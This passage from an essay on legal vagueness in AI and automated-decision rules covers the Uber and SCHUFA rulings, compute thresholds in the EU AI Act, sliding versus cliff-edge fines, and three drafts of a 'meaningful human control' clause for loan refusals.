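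If Løvold is right, vagueness did not make these talks fail. Russia objected to "negotiate" because everybody understood the word, and the conference could agree on "instrument" because an instrument might or might not be binding. The outcome is also weak evidence about whether a court could enforce a duty of human control, since the states never created that duty.

### Fired by Uber

A similar question arises in data protection law. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes.

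The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A company could hire somebody to approve whatever the computer proposes and then say that a human had decided. European data protection authorities addressed this in 2018 with guidance that the oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had accused four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, of fraud and closed their accounts. Its software had flagged suspicious patterns. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków had then examined the cases, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this as real human involvement.

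The appeal court, however, concluded that Uber had not proved the Kraków employees' involvement to be much more than "purely symbolic". Uber had sent the drivers standard messages that explained little, and it had not shown that anyone spoke to them before closing their accounts. It had also not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.

The judges reached this result without saying how many minutes of review would have been enough. The problems that counted against Uber were close to those Crootof finds with the person at the red light, who lacks training and information. Uber also had to show that its staff had really decided, and only Uber had access to the evidence. The same process might have passed if the records had been different. This vague standard had consequences, since a Dutch court later ordered Uber to pay more than half a million euros for not fully obeying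 the order to explain its decisions to two of the drivers.

### A score that decides

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a less clear-cut case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

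The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer's loan application. The EU court therefore held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would owe the woman a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked.

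"Draws strongly" is as vague as any term in the weapons talks. A lender that refuses 99% of applicants with poor scores clearly draws strongly on them, but if it refused 60%, it would be hard to say. Still, the test lets a court ask how often people depart from the computer's suggestions, rather than how carefully somebody examined one file, as in the Uber case. A low rate can mislead, because reviewers would seldom overrule a very accurate system even if they studied every file for ten minutes.

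### The British test

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22, so that a decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's finances or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers decide by regulation whether human involvement in particular kinds of case counts as meaningful.

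Parliament also now lets companies use most personal data to make significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human review it if asked. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data, such as health information.

So if a British lender's reviewer spends 45 seconds on each refusal, it may be unclear whether her involvement is meaningful. This matters mostly because it determines whether the lender owes its customers these safeguards. The lender can largely avoid the question by offering them to everyone it refuses.

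## Ways to make a vague commitment easier to enforce

Most companies can't avoid a vague word as easily as British lenders can, but drafters can still try to reduce the number of borderline cases or decide in advance which side loses them.

### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". That phrase is hard to apply on its own, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, the Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" essential to systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

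A developer can estimate how much computation it will use before it starts training, so a threshold gives it a warning that the words "systemic risk" don't. Small developers can see at once that they are far below the threshold. But lawmakers care about what a model can do, and computation is only a proxy for that, one that has become less reliable.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that in April 2025 there were about 30 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two with more than 10²⁶. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the hundred or more models forecast to be above 10²⁵ FLOP are unlikely to all meet that definition.

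Thresholds also miss some models they should catch. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing thresholds count the computation used to train a model but not the computation it uses to answer. A developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way, which is well below both thresholds. He thinks thresholds are useful for a first screening but not enough on their own. That seems fair for 2026, since a developer below the threshold is probably still small but doesn't necessarily have a weak model.

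The EU can correct some of these mistakes, because the Commission may designate a model below the threshold, and a company above it may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins and took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The power to designate models makes the threshold harder to evade, but it brings back some uncertainty, since ESM3's developer can't rely on being below it.

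Someone also has to keep the threshold up to date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, and notes that the Act allows such changes but contains no formula for making them. It adds that no regime has an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. Even an honest developer may be unsure what to count. If it trains a large model and then uses that model's answers to train a small one, it may be unclear whether the small model's total should include the computation used to train the large one.

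### Examples on both sides

Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women lined up by height and asks where they become "tall". Nobody can answer sensibly without knowing why the distinction is being drawn, or at least that one particular woman counts as tall. American jurors often get neither kind of help. In many states, they decide whether a reckless killing was murder or manslaughter by asking whether it showed "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Judges are reluctant to describe earlier cases to them, and jurors don't usually learn how the sentences for the two crimes differ.

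The drafters of an AI commitment can easily include examples to compare new cases with. They could specify that a loan reviewer who approves files without opening them doesn't have meaningful control, and that one who reads each file and is free to overturn the system's proposal does. Those two cases would then be beyond dispute, and a lender with a new arrangement could ask which of them it resembles more. Examples probably help most when some meet the standard and others don't. The law in Samuel Johnson's case named four kinds of violent felony but gave no example of a crime too mild to count.

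Drafters can list only the cases they have thought of, and a court may assume they left others out on purpose unless they state that the list is incomplete. Cases that fall between the listed examples also stay as vague as before. A list that covers unopened files and ten-minute reviews, for instance, gives little help with a 45-second review.

### Presumptions and safe harbours

A presumption is a conclusion that the adjudicator must reach unless somebody proves otherwise. Unlike the ordinary burden of proof, it can settle doubt about whether a word applies as well as doubt about the facts. For example, a law could presume that a review of less than a minute does not give meaningful control unless the lender shows that it does. The 45-second review would still be borderline, but both sides would know who loses if the doubt remains. The lender would also have a reason to keep the kind of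 records that Uber couldn't produce. The drawback is that a lender with fast and excellent reviewers would have to pay to prove that their reviews give meaningful control, and might fail.

A safe harbour protects a company that takes certain listed steps. Since 2018 Ohio has given businesses a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The business doesn't need to know exactly how much security a court would consider reasonable, though it does need to know what "reasonably conforms" means. But companies may take the listed steps and stop there, even when they can see the steps aren't working.

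Writing a list of what a vague term requires can take years. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies prepare at the Commission's request. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the meantime, developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, but doing so does not give them the same presumption of compliance.

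### Asking first

One commitment in that code requires developers to divide responsibility for systemic risk under four headings: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It isn't obvious from these who in a company should do what. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's technology department, interprets the headings by their wording, purpose and surrounding law to produce a detailed checklist. The same commitment also requires developers to promote a "healthy risk culture". The report offers priorities for this but no detailed checklist, and it is hard to imagine one that would settle whether a developer had complied.

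Guidance like this takes little effort to follow, but it often comes late. The report appeared at the end of October, almost three months after the rules for these models became enforceable. Guidance also may not bind a court, as with the Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system.

Some evidence suggests that clarifying a rule makes AI models apply it more consistently, and the same may be true of people. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had a panel of AI models judge whether responses complied with written principles, using 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. The models agreed more often after the researchers rewrote unclear principles or told them which method of interpretation to use. A drafter could similarly give thirty sample cases to several readers and rewrite the clause wherever they disagree.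 Agreement doesn't prove that the readers are right, since they might all choose a reading that defeats the clause's purpose.

With an advance ruling, a company describes what it plans to do and the regulator says whether that would comply. Tax authorities have done this for decades. Advance rulings are the most direct answer to the complaint about fair warning, because a lender that wants to use 45-second reviews can find out first whether they are allowed. But rulings take up officials' time, and companies have to reveal their plans. A ruling also covers only the facts the lender described. If the lender promised experienced reviewers and later replaces some of them with temporary staff, it may be unclear whether the ruling still applies.

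### Someone else to decide

The examples and presumptions would not have helped much in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex if OpenAI had applied them to itself. An independent adjudicator takes the decision away from the party that gains from a lenient reading, although it does not make the words clearer at first. If the adjudicator publishes its reasons, each ruling also gives later companies another example.

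The European Commission is now such an adjudicator for general-purpose models. The EU's rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

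Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, noted that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect. That is about one person for each model already above the threshold in April 2025. The unit will also have to decide for itself how much risk is too much. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, and cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers's criticism that companies largely certify their own systems.

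### Where the vagueness goes

Defining a vague term makes a commitment easier to enforce if the definition is easier to apply than the term itself. The definition will usually leave some borderline cases, because most words have them. Suppose a clause covers "high-impact decisions", defined as decisions that significantly affect someone's access to credit, work or housing. A court would still have to decide whether cutting a £200 overdraft is significant. The drafter could add that an effect is significant if it costs the person at least £500. That threshold helps with the overdraft, but somebody would still have to put a monetary value on a job interview that an applicant never got.

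Weber's *The Non-Conservativeness of Legal Definitions* identifies another drawback of defining vague terms in law. He argues that ordinary vague words have "cluster vagueness", unlike the words in a heap series, where one quantity changes bit by bit. "Control" seems to be a good example, since it depends on a person's time, knowledge and authority. A law that defines control as 60 seconds of review therefore changes the word's meaning as well as making it more precise. Weber thinks lawmakers should avoid such definitions if they want legal language to match ordinary language, which can help us deal with a gap in the law as soon as we notice it. For example, if a court learns that the reviewers were asleep, it can find that nobody was in control under the ordinary meaning, whereas the definition only lets it check how long they had the file.

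Readers of a legal text may not know which of its terms, or even which text, is the operative one. Schauer calls this second-order vagueness, according to the abstract in *Schauer on Vagueness In Law* (2016). The AI Act seems to have this problem. Under one article, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, but another article defines "systemic risk" separately. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that a model has to satisfy both. If a model is over 10²⁵ FLOP but arguably poses no such risk, the developer can't determine which article decides by counting its FLOP more exactly. OpenAI's two frameworks create a similar doubt about which of its promises California can enforce. Drafters can prevent much of this by stating which definition or document prevails.

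### Fines that grow with the breach

Kolber mainly proposes making the exact position of the line matter less. He calls a law "bumpy" if a small change in conduct sometimes has no effect on the outcome and sometimes has a dramatic one. Under a "smooth" law, the outcome changes gradually as conduct changes. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) contrasts a flat $100 speeding fine with a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit. Either kind of fine could enforce a numerical limit or a ban on "unsafe" speeds.

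American accident law has already moved in this direction. Many states used to refuse all compensation to victims who were even slightly to blame for their injuries, but most now reduce the award in proportion to the victim's share of the blame. Under a smooth law, a court's small error in drawing the line has only a small effect on the outcome.

Suppose a law requires meaningful human control of loan refusals. One reasonable judge thinks this means a person must spend an average of 60 seconds on each file, and another thinks it means 65. A cliff-edge fine costs the lender £100,000 a year for any breach, while a sliding fine costs it £2,000 a year for each second its average falls short.

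| Average review | Cliff-edge fine, 60-second judge | Cliff-edge fine, 65-second judge | Sliding fine, 60-second judge | Sliding fine, 65-second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 seconds | £0 | £100,000 | £0 | £8,000 |
| 59 seconds | £100,000 | £100,000 | £2,000 | £12,000 |
| 45 seconds | £100,000 | £100,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 |
| 0 seconds | £100,000 | £100,000 | £120,000 | £130,000 |

With the cliff edge, a lender at 61 seconds could lose £100,000 because of which judge it got, whereas the choice of judge never changes the sliding fine by more than £10,000. The sliding fine also treats lenders at 61 and 59 seconds nearly alike, which would have helped the judge in the million raves example.

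The two fines also give a lender different reasons to improve. Once it is at 59 seconds, the cliff-edge fine gives it no reason not to drop to zero. Suppose reviewers cost £30 an hour and the lender refuses 100,000 loans a year. Each second it cuts then saves

100,000 × £30 / 3,600 ≈ £833 a year.

The sliding fine outweighs this saving if the regulator's chance of catching the lender is above 833/2,000, or about 42%. If the chance is lower, the lender can expect to save more than it pays in fines.

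Research on speeding suggests that people may not respond that precisely to the shape of a fine. In Finland, fines jump and start to depend on income once a driver is more than 20 km/h over the limit. A standard economic model predicts that drivers will cluster just below that speed, but Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found that they don't. Larger fines did reduce reoffending for a short time. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed-camera records of more than a million cars and found that getting a ticket reduced speeding by a third, while a higher fine added little. So catching more breaches may matter more than how the fine rises. But a lender tracks its review times and employs lawyers, so it would probably notice a sudden jump in the fine that a driver overlooks.

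A sliding fine still needs a point where liability begins. The fine is zero until the average review time falls below some threshold, and the word "meaningful" doesn't settle whether that threshold is 60 seconds or 61. Kolber accepts that punishment needs a starting point. He doesn't want the state to lock somebody up for ten minutes over a small betrayal of a friend, and he notes that the first night in prison is much worse than the thousandth. But a sliding fine is smallest where liability is most in doubt, so a lender wrongly fined for being one second short loses only £2,000.

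This answer works only for sanctions that can start small. A finding of breach may let a business partner cancel a contract or bring the lender bad press, whether the review was one second too short or sixty. The Commission can set a fine at any amount, but it is harder to exclude a model from the European market by degrees. Smooth laws also cost more to apply, as Kolber concedes, because a court has to determine the extent of the breach. They also require something measurable, and there is no unit for a reviewer's freedom to disagree with the system, which matters at least as much as her time.

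### One clause, three drafts

The effect of these devices is easier to see in a single clause. The bare standard reads:

> High-impact decisions shall remain under meaningful human control.

A numerical rule for lenders might be:

> Before a lender refuses a loan of £1,000 or more, a person shall review the file for at least 60 seconds.

A longer draft keeps the standard and adds to it:

> High-impact decisions, such as refusing a loan, shall remain under meaningful human control.
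>
> (a) A reviewer has such control if, for example, she reads the file, sees the system's main reasons and is free to overturn its proposal. She does not have it if, for example, she approves files without opening them or loses pay for overturning proposals.
>
> (b) If reviews average less than 60 seconds, or the lender has no record of them, the Lending Tribunal shall presume that control was not meaningful unless the lender proves otherwise.
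>
> (c) The Lending Tribunal shall be independent of lenders. It shall decide disputes, publish its reasons and, on request, rule on planned arrangements.

Here is how four lenders, each refusing loans of £5,000, would fare.

| What the lender's staff do | Bare standard | Numerical rule | Longer draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve refusals 200 at a time without opening the files | Breach | Breach | Breach, under (a) |
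| Read each file and the system's reasons for ten minutes, and overturn proposals freely | Complies | Complies | Complies, under (a) |
| Read a one-page summary for 45 seconds, and occasionally overturn a proposal | Unclear | Breach | Breach, unless the lender proves otherwise |
| Keep each file open for 61 seconds, but lose pay for every proposal they overturn | Probably a breach | Complies | Breach, under (a) |

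All three drafts lead to the same result for unopened files and for ten-minute reviews. The numerical rule makes the 45-second review easy to decide quickly, but the result may be wrong. If the summaries are good, requiring another 15 seconds may add to the lender's staff costs without improving the review.

Under the longer draft, the lender can try to prove that its reviews work, for example by slipping a hundred files with known mistakes into the queue. If reviewers catch 95 of them with 45 seconds per file and 96 with ten minutes, the lender should win. If they catch only 50, it should lose. If they catch 80, the tribunal may not know whether the reviews work, and the lender then loses because of the presumption against it. The lender could have avoided the surprise by asking for a ruling before it started.

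The numerical rule fails badly with the lender that docks pay, because that lender has fully complied with it. The bare standard probably leads to the right result, but somebody has to argue the case, and the clause doesn't specify who will hear it. The longer draft covers this lender because the drafter happened to think of docked pay. Another lender might instead promote whoever overturns the fewest proposals. No example in the draft covers that, so the tribunal would have to interpret the word "meaningful" and ask whether those reviewers were free to disagree.

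The longer draft is also the most expensive because it requires funding a tribunal. That expense may be reasonable for a law that covers hundreds of lenders. Two companies writing a contract could name an arbitrator instead. A developer that publishes a safety framework can't create a tribunal, but it could name an outside auditor and promise to accept the auditor's reading of the framework, even when it disagrees.
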